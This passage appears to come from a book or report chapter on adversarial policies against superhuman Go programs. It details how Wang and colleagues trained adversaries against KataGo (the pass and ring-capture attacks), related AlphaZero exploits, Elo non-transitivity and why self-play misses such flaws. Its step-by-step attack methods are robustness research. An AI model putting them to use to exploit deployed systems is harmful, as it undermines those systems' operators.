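KataGo learned through self-play. Its policy network learned to imitate the moves that the search chose, and its value network learned to predict who won. Better networks improved the search, which then gave them better examples to learn from.

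Wang and colleagues mainly attacked a network they call Latest, whose training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100, a datacenter graphics processor. Without search, Latest plays like a weak professional. They estimate that it becomes superhuman at about 128 visits a move, and that with 512 visits its rating is over 600 points above the best human's. These estimates link Latest to human players indirectly, through results between programs and then games between programs and humans. ELF OpenGo, an older program that an early version of KataGo surpassed, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

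### Training an adversary against KataGo

The attacker in this experiment has gray-box access, meaning it can run the victim's network on any position but cannot see the weights. Anyone with a copy of a Go program has at least this level of access. During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass.

Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's training procedure by replacing self-play with victim-play. In self-play, a program plays both sides and learns from the moves of both. In victim-play, the adversary plays against a frozen victim and learns only from positions where it is the adversary's turn, because learning from the victim's moves as well would teach it to imitate the victim.

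The adversary's search also had to change, because ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the searcher would. That assumption is reasonable in self-play but wrong here. At the victim's turns in the tree, the search instead draws a move from the victim's own policy network, treating the game as the single-agent problem described in the first section. At the adversary's turns, it uses the formula above, with averages that leave out most positions where the victim is to move.

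This search predicts a victim perfectly only if the victim doesn't search, and it underestimates a victim that does. A more accurate version runs the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns in the tree, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. If the adversary used 600 visits against a victim using 4,096, one move could take over two million network evaluations. Wang and colleagues used the faster version for training and most of their tests.

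The adversary's network starts with random weights because copying the victim's weights would require more access than the attack assumes. A random start also encourages the adversary to learn to exploit weaknesses instead of just becoming a stronger Go player. The adversary's network is much smaller than the victim's and needs about a fiftieth of the computation per position.

An adversary that starts from random at first loses every game to KataGo and learns little from losing. KataGo's training method helps because it includes side tasks, such as predicting which player will end up owning each point, that a network can learn from even in lost games. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum, in which the adversary began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold.

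The curriculum for the first attack had six stages, all against victims that did not search. The curriculum for the second had 28 stages. It started with a very early victim network, worked up to Latest, and then raised the victim's search visits in steps from 1 to 131,072. The adversary moved to the next stage when its win rate reached a threshold, which was 50% at first and 75% once the victim began to search.

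This curriculum relied on the KataGo project's public archive of old networks. If the target program had no such archive, an attacker could adjust the difficulty only by changing how much the target searches, which might not be enough for a randomly initialized network to start learning.

Wang and colleagues tracked how much computing they used as well as their win rates, because someone who trained KataGo for longer, or gave it more time to think, would also beat the original without finding any flaw in it. They also checked that their two adversaries were weak players in general, and both lose to human amateurs.

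### The pass attack

The first adversary beat Latest without search in 99.9% of games. Its training took 20.4 V100 days, or 0.13% of what Latest had needed.

In a typical game, the adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo is much stronger. KataGo could capture most of these stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The score is based on the board as it stands, so the adversary scores its corner, but KataGo gets nothing for most of the area it dominates because the adversary's stray stones border the empty points there.

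Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its final move, its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted an average winning margin of 134.5 points, although KataGo was one move from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a network of this type can learn to judge such positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged the positions because they look very different from anything in its self-play games.

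As with the robots, one can ask whether any strange opponent would have done as well. Wang and colleagues tried four simple programs, including one that plays random moves around the edge of the board and one that mirrors KataGo's moves. The edge player did best, winning 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. But the simple programs mostly won because of White's 6.5 bonus points, and they almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with either color, often by more than 50 points. So KataGo without search was already somewhat vulnerable to odd play, and training an adversary made a win nearly certain.

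A small amount of search by KataGo defeats the pass attack. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. Giving the adversary the more accurate search raised its win rate to 88%, but this dropped to 8% when KataGo used 16 visits, and at 32 or more visits the attack failed.

### Was it a technicality?

A Go player shown the final position of one of these games would probably say KataGo had won. The adversary's scattered stones are dead, and two human players would agree to remove them. On this view, KataGo passed because it had learned to play as people do, and it lost only because the researchers scored the game in a way no human player would.

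Wang and colleagues reject the explanation that KataGo was playing by human conventions. They had switched off its optional features for passing in a more human way and configured it for the rules they used to score the games. The network receives the rules as part of its input, and it had trained under these rules at least as often as under any others. David Wu estimated that a few percent of the training games used them, rising to 10% or even 20% if one includes rule sets that differ only in ways irrelevant here.

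I think this reply succeeds against the charge of unfairness.

It is unclear how much the result shows about KataGo's ability at Go. KataGo failed at the task it was trained for, but a difference between that task and Go as people play it decided these games. The failure also disappeared when KataGo used a little search, and hardly anyone runs it without search when strength matters.

Wang and colleagues then removed the disputed behavior by patching KataGo by hand so that it could pass only when it had no legal move left outside its own pass-alive territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program, which confirmed that passing had caused KataGo's earlier losses. The patched program won about 46% of its games against the unpatched one, so the patch weakened it slightly.

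The patch also created a new flaw. Go positions sometimes contain a standoff, known as seki, in which whoever plays first loses stones. Both players should leave it alone and pass if they have no other useful moves. The patched KataGo is not allowed to pass, so it plays into the standoff and loses its stones. In a separate run starting from an early KataGo network's weights, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that repeatedly set up such standoffs. It consistently beat the patched program but lost to the unpatched one.

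### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack against the patched KataGo, training a new adversary from random weights. The new adversary leads KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. The table gives the adversary's results with 600 visits a move.

| Victim | Victim's visits a move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
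| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The scoring objection does not apply to these games. Captured groups leave the board during play, before scoring, so the loss counts under human rules too. Wang and colleagues verified that the adversary never won by passing early. It also beat the unpatched program, so it was not exploiting a quirk of the patch.

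The margins also make the wins hard to dispute. FAR AI, the research organization behind much of this work, published sample games on its website *Adversarial policies in Go*. The site lists eight wins for the adversary against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and two losses, by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The adversary gives up most of the board to set up the capture, so when the capture fails it has almost nothing left.

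Training this adversary took 2,223 V100 days, far more than the pass adversary took and about 14% of the computing used to train Latest. The percentage is probably a little high, because Wang and colleagues deliberately used a low estimate of the computing used to train KataGo. Much of the adversary's computing went into running the victim with heavy search in the later stages of training. The adversary needed less than 2% as many games as KataGo had played. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

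The adversary won in other ways before it settled on the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, examined games from throughout the training and could not identify a pattern in the early wins. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating Latest when Latest played without search. It built up a large KataGo group with few liberties, surrounded by distractions, and captured the group when KataGo filled one of its own last liberties. This almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Rings became the usual method from about 270 million steps, but the adversary did not begin to beat KataGo regularly with search turned on until near 500 million.

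### How much search helps

A search of ten million visits takes more than an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware, and is about a hundred times what the developers of ELF OpenGo used in their games against professionals. The 72% figure is less precise than the others because it comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. To finish these games in reasonable time, Wang and colleagues also split the search across 1,024 parallel threads, which makes a program somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits on one thread. Despite both limitations, the games still show that a program far stronger than any human lost most of the time to this adversary.

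Search does help, as the falling win rates suggest. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly on ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits. In each game, Pelrine found the last position from which KataGo could still have won, and the team gave KataGo more visits there. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

The adversary partly made up for this by preparing its captures earlier. KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in a sample of 25 adversary wins at the lower search level, and 8.4 moves before it in 25 wins at ten million visits. A longer delay makes the capture harder for a search to foresee, because the number of possible continuations multiplies with each move. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, it still chose a losing move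 in all five.

The adversary's search was crude, so the reported win rates may understate how vulnerable KataGo is. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of those losses it made a mistake after reaching a winning position. Wang and colleagues retried these five positions, letting the adversary simulate KataGo's search as well as its policy network. With enough simulated search, it found the right move in all five, and in two of them ten simulated visits were enough. Winning all five games would have raised its total from 41 wins to 46.

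Giving the adversary more visits did not help in the same way. It did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more than 600 brought no gain. The adversary apparently benefits much more from knowing how KataGo will reply than from looking further ahead.

### A ring on the board

Wang and colleagues describe a game in which the adversary played White against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. White opened poorly, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage.

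At move 20 the adversary, playing White, began to build a small, square group in one quarter of the board that was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it played close to the edges and let KataGo, playing Black, take the center. This probably helped White later, because KataGo was so strong in the center that it did not need to answer several White moves there.

From move 74 the adversary, playing White, used its supposedly dead stones as the core of a trap. KataGo's stones had to go around them, and over about the next hundred moves they formed a loop that closed in the upper left. Meanwhile the adversary built a second wall around the loop. This left the loop between two groups of White stones, with no secure connection to the rest of KataGo's stones.

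KataGo could have saved the ring with one straightforward move at any time before move 189. According to Wang and colleagues, even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found it. KataGo played elsewhere, and White's move 189 closed the last way out. The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black could no longer avoid the loss.

In such games, KataGo's value network typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence until very late, often until one move before White captured the ring, and then the estimate collapsed. In some games it swung back and forth before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less extreme. KataGo's high estimates explain why it didn't defend, since a player that judges itself far ahead and its large group safe has no reason to use a move protecting that group.

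In each of ten games that the adversary lost, it had formed a ring or come within one stone of forming one. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately or with one more correct move, but failed to. In some of these four, its search had treated KataGo as a program that doesn't search and had wrongly predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended. In the other six games, KataGo broke through the encirclement, but players also make such moves when tidying up a won game, so they are not good evidence that KataGo had recognized the danger.

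### What differs inside the network

To find out whether the ring shape itself caused KataGo's errors, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, changing the color of a single stone broke the ring but barely affected the score and didn't change the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently. Like the blinding of the robot runner, this test gives good evidence of what caused the errors, in this case the closed loop.

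They then compared the network's internal activity on the two boards. Each layer has a set of channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board depending on whether the ring was closed. No earlier layer showed a comparable difference. The difference was fainter when the ring was safe anyway, and it disappeared in a control pair where the loop was already broken in both positions. The same channels also stood out when Wang and colleagues compared Latest with a later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions.

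These channels respond to rings, but the error may start in an earlier layer. When Wang and colleagues compared whole layers of the original and retrained networks, the difference grew sharply at around layer 21, well before layer 26. They did not run the more direct test of overwriting the channels during a game to see whether KataGo would then defend its ring.

David Wu has suggested that the error comes from how the network counts liberties. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to pass information about liberties from stone to stone. In a ring, that information can travel all the way around, and the network may not detect the repetition. It would then count the same liberties several times and judge the ring to be very safe. This explanation fits KataGo's high confidence and the effect of breaking the loop with a single stone, but the activation comparison doesn't test it.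 Closed loops are also rare in ordinary games, so self-play would have given KataGo few chances to correct the mistake.

Human players can carry out the ring attack themselves, and it works on other Go programs too, so it does not depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a computer could find.

### The AlphaZero exploiter

Timbers and colleagues, whose measurements of exploitability appeared earlier, had meanwhile attacked a different Go program, a reproduction of DeepMind's AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo builds on. During its search, their exploiter also used the victim's policy network to predict the victim's moves.

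Timbers and colleagues first trained the exploiter directly against AlphaZero with 800 visits a move. They tested two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how the value network learned, and the exploiter won roughly 20% of its games against the standard version and 40% against the variant. They then introduced a curriculum that started at one visit and rose in steps to 800, and the win rate improved to around 90%. They do not say in the text how much search AlphaZero was using when the exploiter reached that figure. Wang and colleagues interpret the training curves as showing a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits.

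On that reading, the curriculum made a large difference even at 800 visits. The same victims had looked much safer when the attacker trained against full-strength opponents from the start because, as in the poker tests, the attack was weak.

The strength of this AlphaZero is less certain than KataGo's. The program is proprietary and never played people, so Wang and colleagues estimated its level at 800 visits through other programs of known strength. Their estimates ranged from about the top 300 human players to slightly superhuman, depending on the comparison program. KataGo with ten million visits is far stronger. Timbers and colleagues also focus on win rates in discussing Go and do not describe how the exploiter won. Without the games, or results against other opponents, we can't tell whether it found a specific blind spot or played good Go with the advantage of knowing its opponent's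 likely replies.

When the two AlphaZero versions played each other, the standard version won only 23% of games, so anyone choosing between them by head-to-head record would have picked the variant. Yet the variant lost to the exploiter about twice as often as the standard version. This ranking by exploitability is tentative because it comes from the attack without a curriculum, and a better attack might have closed the gap or reversed it.

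## Non-transitivity, and why ratings miss these weaknesses

Someone who discovered a faster way to train Go programs could use little compute to train one that beats KataGo, without finding any flaw in KataGo. Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call that an attack, so they look for non-transitivity as well as a high win rate and low training compute. Non-transitivity means that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Here the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and amateurs beat the adversary. If the adversary were simply better at Go than KataGo, amateurs would have no chance against it.

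### The amateur games

One member of the team, a Go novice, played each adversary by hand twice, once as Black and once as White. The novice beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 points as White, and easily won both games against the pass adversary. The adversaries used their usual 600 visits a move.

The team also put the cyclic adversary on KGS, a public Go server, for a month, which gives stronger evidence than the four games by one of the researchers. It played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu. Amateur ranks run from around 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, followed by the dan ranks, so 17 kyu is the level of someone still learning the game.

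The adversary was handicapped in these games because its search uses KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies, and people do not reply as KataGo does. Wang and colleagues conjecture that an accurate model of its human opponents would not have helped it win many more games, because the adversary also does poorly against some other versions of KataGo. They did not test this, but better predictions would have to improve the adversary enormously to make it a strong player.

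A cycle alone does not show that a victim has a serious flaw, since three players of similar strength can form one if their styles clash. The robot contests contained a cycle too, because the blinded runner beat the adversary but did worse than the sighted runner against an ordinary blocker. The Go cycle stands out because its players differ so much in strength, from a novice to a program that no human can normally beat. Checking for cycles can also miss real exploits. A Go expert who uses the ring attack exploits the same flaw in KataGo, but amateurs don't beat the expert, so there is no cycle.

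### What a single rating predicts

Chess and Go players usually measure strength with the Elo system, which gives each player one number. If players $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the system predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(r_i-r_j)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the victim beats an amateur in 99% of games and the amateur beats the adversary in 90%. These are odds of 99 to 1 and 9 to 1, or rating gaps of 798 and 382 points. Rating gaps add, so odds multiply, and the victim should beat the adversary at odds of 891 to 1. The adversary's predicted chance of winning is 1 in 892, or about 0.1%.

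The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The Elo formula would predict that win rate if the adversary were rated 623 points above KataGo, but the illustrative figures put it 1,180 points below. More realistic figures would make the prediction even less accurate, because a novice would win far fewer than one in a hundred games against KataGo.

### The transitive and cyclic parts of a game

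Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, separate what ratings can express about a set of results from what they cannot. They convert each win probability $p_{ij}$ into log-odds, which in Elo points are $A_{ij} = 400\log_{10}\big(p_{ij}/(1-p_{ij})\big)$. With $n$ players, they then write

$$A_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + C_{ij}, \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} A_{ij}$$

Each player's rating $r_i$ is the average of its row in the matrix. The rating differences are the transitive part of the game, and the remainder $C_{ij}$ is the cyclic part.

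With the victim, the amateur and the adversary in that order, the two illustrative figures and the observed 97.3% give

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 798 & -623 \\ -798 & 0 & 382 \\ 623 & -382 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The row averages are 58 for the victim, −139 for the amateur and 80 for the adversary. Subtracting the rating differences leaves the cyclic part.

| Pairing | Win rate of the player named first | Log-odds in Elo points | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
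|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim against amateur | 99% | 798 | 197 | 601 |
| Amateur against adversary | 90% | 382 | −219 | 601 |
| Adversary against victim | 97.3% | 623 | 22 | 601 |

The cyclic part is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player beats the next about 97% of the time. The ratings account for little of the results, and they rank the adversary first. The standard Elo calculation matches each player's total wins instead of averaging log-odds. If every pair plays equally often, it also ranks the adversary first, and it predicts that the higher-rated player will win only 52% to 55% of games in each pairing.

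The adversary's rating depends mostly on whom it plays. It ranked as a novice against people on KGS, but a record of games against only KataGo would have put it above every other Go program. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that one can inflate an agent's Elo rating just by adding copies of an opponent it beats.

They also show that Elo can reproduce a set of results exactly only if the log-odds around every loop of three players sum to zero. Here they sum to 1,803. A larger pool can have many more such discrepancies. According to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), the cyclic part for $m$ players has $(m-1)(m-2)/2$ independent numbers. With 100 players there are 4,950 pairings, but the ratings supply only 99 independent differences, so a rating list cannot record the other 4,851 numbers.

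Cycles appeared among ordinary Go programs before anyone trained an adversary against KataGo. A version of AlphaGo that used its value network won 70% of its games against a version that used its policy network. The policy version beat an older program, Zen, in every game, yet Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues predicted all three winners correctly by giving each program two extra numbers to capture how styles interact. But they fitted these numbers to games already played, so the method can't predict how a victim will do against an opponent it has never met.

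A game can have a large cyclic part without containing a cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a three-player game with a clear order of strength that Elo still gets wrong. If the best player beats each of the others 55% of the time and the second-best beats the weakest 95% of the time, Elo ranks the second-best player first because it wins more games overall. An actual cycle, which the KGS games help to establish, is therefore stronger evidence of an exploit than a failed Elo prediction.

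### Does non-transitivity fade as skill rises?

In 2019, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that, under mild conditions, any symmetric two-player zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The theorem does not determine how large each part is, or whether the cyclic part matters among strong players.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that non-transitivity matters less as players improve. They picture a game as a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The shape is widest at middling skill and narrows toward perfect play.

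In a simple version of this model, strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles can occur only within a layer. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their proof, each player uses its early moves to signal an identification number, and then both play to win or lose according to a fixed table. Nobody trying to win would play like this, and they place such strategies in the wide middle of the spinning top. They do not prove that cycles become rare among the strongest strategies.

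Their evidence for that comes from experiments on nine games. For most of these, they made about 1,000 agents from standard search programs, varying how far each one searched and including some that tried to lose. They measured non-transitivity by finding an equilibrium mix of the agents, setting aside the agents in it as one cluster, and repeating this with the rest. The clusters were largest among agents of medium skill. But in Colonel Blotto, where players divide a budget among contested areas, the clusters kept growing as skill rose, so the pattern does not hold in every zero-sum game. *JiangJun* (2023) later reported the narrowing in real-world data on Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

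Wang and colleagues take the spinning-top claim to imply that comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. They present their adversary as evidence against the claim, but whether it counts as such depends on how one reads the claim.

The adversary beats KataGo, so it cannot be in a lower layer than KataGo. It loses to amateurs, so it cannot be in a higher layer than they are. All three must therefore share a layer. If KataGo is near the upper end of the spinning top, the spinning top is still wide enough there to include a player that loses to amateurs.

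Czarnecki and colleagues could reply that KataGo is not near the top, because height in their hypothesis means closeness to perfect play, and a program can be far better than any human without being close to perfect. They may well be right, but the hypothesis is then much less reassuring. No one knows how far KataGo is from perfect play, so no one could tell when a program was strong enough to be safe from weak opponents.

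The experiments did not cover policies like the adversary either. The Go experiment used a 3-by-3 board, and none of the search agents had trained to beat a particular victim. Czarnecki and colleagues also say that strategies in real games do not fall neatly into layers. Their clusters require only that a higher cluster as a whole do at least as well as a lower one, so a strategy in the lower cluster can still beat one in the higher cluster. They warn that reinforcement learning may find very weak strategies that still beat the opponents it trains against, and they cite the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

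The Go result therefore limits the spinning-top claim without refuting it. The experiments suggest that cycles become rarer among stronger players that learned in ordinary ways. But this does not show that a strong player is safe from every weak one, particularly one trained to beat it.

### Why self-play can miss the exploiter

Self-play leaves such weaknesses, which is surprising at first because the agent spends its whole training facing an opponent that is trying to win. Idealized versions of self-play also have mathematical guarantees. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly switches to a best response to the average of its opponent's past play. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit.

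Practical self-play improves a network gradually instead of computing an exact best response, and the opponent is usually a current or recent copy instead of an average of all past versions. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that training a new version to beat the last one assumes transitivity, meaning that a version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that always plays rock would learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, beating its previous version each time without ever improving.

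Averaging over past versions would solve this problem in rock-paper-scissors, but developers normally deploy the last network. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026), a preprint on training methods for zero-sum games, describes the standard result that in simple gradient-based self-play, the latest policy circles the equilibrium while the average over time converges to it.

Self-play removes many weaknesses. Wang and colleagues expect it to find easily discovered exploits and teach the agent to resist them. The remaining exploits are those a similar player would be unlikely to try. In KataGo's self-play, the same network evaluates the position for both sides. If it wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, neither side has reason to attack or defend the ring, so self-play doesn't produce the games that would correct the mistake. Wang and colleagues did not examine the self-play games to test this explanation.

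Training can also settle in a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change to its policy but a large change might win easily. The ring attack probably requires a large change, because a version of KataGo that began to sacrifice territory for the capture before it could complete it would lose more often. Gleave and colleagues expected their attack to work even on policies in a local equilibrium, because the adversary starts from random weights, probably far from anything the victim faced in training. The adversaries' success confirms that the robot victims and their training partners had not reached a global equilibrium.

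Czarnecki and colleagues show that training is guaranteed to make progress if the training population contains every strategy in a cluster, because any new strategy that beats the whole population must then belong to a higher cluster. But they acknowledge that finding the required population size would mean searching the entire game tree. Developers can train against a more varied population or aim directly at an equilibrium, but they have no simple way to check that they have included every relevant style.

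### What this means for testing

Testing a strong agent against stronger opponents may never produce the positions that its weakness depends on. For KataGo, these opponents might be newer networks, rival programs or top professionals, and playing them shows how well it copes with better play of a familiar kind. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before they did.

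Choosing test opponents by rating can also exclude those that would expose a weakness. Anyone who knew only that KataGo beats amateurs and that amateurs beat the adversary would consider the adversary too weak to test. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that appears dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Results from a limited set of players cannot rule this out without further assumptions. If the adversary is missing from the pool, the victim's rating will not reflect the weakness, however many games are played.

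Testers could easily add weak and eccentric opponents, but variety alone may not be enough. Wang and colleagues also tried their simple hand-written programs against the patched KataGo, and none did well. They found the ring attack only after training an opponent specifically to beat that version.

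## What the weakness is specific to: the opponent, the agent or the training method

A Go program could play like KataGo except that it resigns if its opponent's first ten moves match a secret, randomly chosen sequence. An opponent who knows the sequence wins every game, so the program is maximally exploitable, but anyone else would almost never discover the weakness. With about 350 choices for each move, there are roughly $350^{10}$, or $3\times10^{25}$, possible sequences. An adversary that tried a billion every second would need hundreds of millions of years to try them all.

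Training an adversary would not help, because reinforcement learning builds on partial success, and an opponent who plays nine of the ten secret moves does no better than one who plays none. Researchers have deliberately made agents with flaws like this, known as backdoors, where the agent fails when its opponent behaves in a certain way.

KataGo's trouble with rings of stones is much easier to find because it occurs with rings of many shapes and sizes, in many parts of the board. An adversary can come across a few such positions by chance, win some games and improve from there.

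Both flaws are partner-specific vulnerabilities as defined earlier, but that term can cover three different claims:

- Only one counterpart, or very few, can trigger the failure.
- Only one victim has the flaw.
- A whole family of victims has the flaw, but few counterparts happen to reach the positions that expose it.

The victim's owner can avoid the flaw by switching to another program, unless the whole family shares it. In that case, an attacker can also practice on a public program before attacking a private one.

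### Which counterparts can trigger the failure

The robot contests include both broad and narrow triggers. Even goalkeepers that went limp or moved at random often beat the kickers. The runner in You Shall Not Pass almost never lost to limp or random blockers, but it usually lost to the adversary trained against it. These results don't show whether other runners have the same flaw.

In Go, some failures don't require an adversarial opponent once the right position is on the board. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand that Black can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of Black's separate groups, Black connects them; otherwise, Black connects any two. When KataGo played this position against a copy of itself, it lost as Black 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is following the rule without error over many moves. The position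 looks nothing like those in normal games, so ordinary opponents would never lead KataGo into it.

Rings are rare in normal games, but people can produce them on purpose. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the ring attack himself, without computer help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot unconnected with the team and then the strongest available on the KGS server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another superhuman program, when each used 100,000 visits a move.

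Pelrine even won when he gave JBXKata005 three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra stones that the weaker player gets at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's wall around the ring had many gaps, and at move 141 the bot could easily have saved its stones, but it never did.

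Pelrine is a strong amateur. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 essay about the attack, compares his level to a chess international master's. Weaker players may find the attack harder, because they must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In a forum thread called *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, one player describes capturing a large KataGo group and still losing. Another post reports a win against a KataGo bot limited to a very small search of 50 playouts a move.

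Other players have since used ring attacks to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a closed-source program from the Chinese company Tencent. So any opponent who knows the attack and plays well enough to set it up can exploit the weakness, not just one particular opponent.

### Transfer between versions of KataGo

Researchers often test whether other victims share a flaw by using zero-shot transfer, which means playing an adversary against a victim it never trained on. Wang and colleagues first did this with saved versions of KataGo from different stages of its training.

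The pass adversary, which wins by getting KataGo to pass too early, became more specialized as it trained. It kept winning almost every game against the Latest network, but its win rate against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training fell to around 22%. Both networks played these games without search. In a separate comparison, adversaries trained against one of these two networks did better against that network than against the other. Wang and colleagues conclude that different versions have their own vulnerabilities.

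But the older network was hardly safer. Without search, it lost every game to two of the simple hand-written programs, the one that plays around the edge and another that plays at random. Neither program could beat it when the team stopped it from passing early. So the older network was very easy to trick into passing, and the trained adversary had become too specialized to exploit this fully.

The cyclic adversary likewise did well against this older network but poorly against a much earlier one. Pelrine's analysis of games from an intermediate stage of the adversary's training suggests that the much earlier network resisted the attack better because it often played unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these moves happened to save its large group. It was probably no better at recognizing the danger.

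Transfer to a larger KataGo network was much more successful. The cyclic adversary won all 50 games against a network with 60 blocks of layers (Latest has 40), although it had not trained against that network. The larger network used 200 visits of search per move. The KataGo project trains its current networks on the same collection of self-play games, so it makes sense that they share flaws.

A newer exploit seems more specific to its victim. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained an adversary against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which had already been trained to defend against ring attacks. The adversary wins with a different method, the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. It won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, but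 it never beat Latest, even when Latest used only 4 visits.

The gift attack is also hard for a person to use. Pelrine managed it against KataGo without search but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attack works only if KataGo searches that part of the board enough to choose the gift but not enough to notice what follows. A trained adversary can perhaps meet this condition more precisely than a person can. The lack of transfer doesn't prove that Latest would judge such positions correctly, because the adversary may have been unable to produce them.

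### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

A harder test is whether the cyclic adversary can beat programs developed outside the KataGo project. Wang and colleagues played it against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo at settings they expect to be superhuman. The table also includes two results from Tseng and colleagues. One is against their own Go program, which uses a different type of network. The other is from an adversary they trained against a version of KataGo they had hardened against ring attacks.

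| Adversary | New victim | Victim's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic | Larger KataGo network | 200 visits | 100% |
| Original cyclic | Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 visits | 6.1% |
| Original cyclic | ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts | 3.5% |
| Original cyclic | Program with a different type of network | 512 visits | 2.5% |
| Cyclic, trained against a hardened KataGo | KataGo of December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 36% |

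The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. With so few wins, the true win rates could be roughly twice as high or less than half as high, and the difference between the two programs may be due to chance.

These win rates are low, but they are far too high for a player that loses to novices. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of Wang's team calculates that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-rated human would rank among the best 250 players. The team member adds that the adversary beat both programs by capturing rings, so these were not lucky wins in ordinary play.

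### Why the adversary rarely wins where a person usually does

It may seem odd that the adversary wins so few games against Leela Zero if Leela Zero has the same flaw as KataGo. But a win takes more than a flaw in the victim. The attacker has to get the ring onto the board, the victim has to neglect it, and the attacker has to finish the capture while holding enough of the board to win. Ignoring the rare wins by other means, the chance of winning is

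$$P(\text{win}) = P(\text{ring}) \times P(\text{neglect} \mid \text{ring}) \times P(\text{finish} \mid \text{neglect})$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the victim fails to defend 95% of the rings it forms. An attacker that gets the victim to form a ring in 13% of games and completes half of the captures wins 0.13 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 6%, of its games. An expert who succeeds at each of these tasks 99% of the time wins about 93%. The victim's flaw is the same in both cases, so a low zero-shot win rate doesn't show that the victim is mostly sound.

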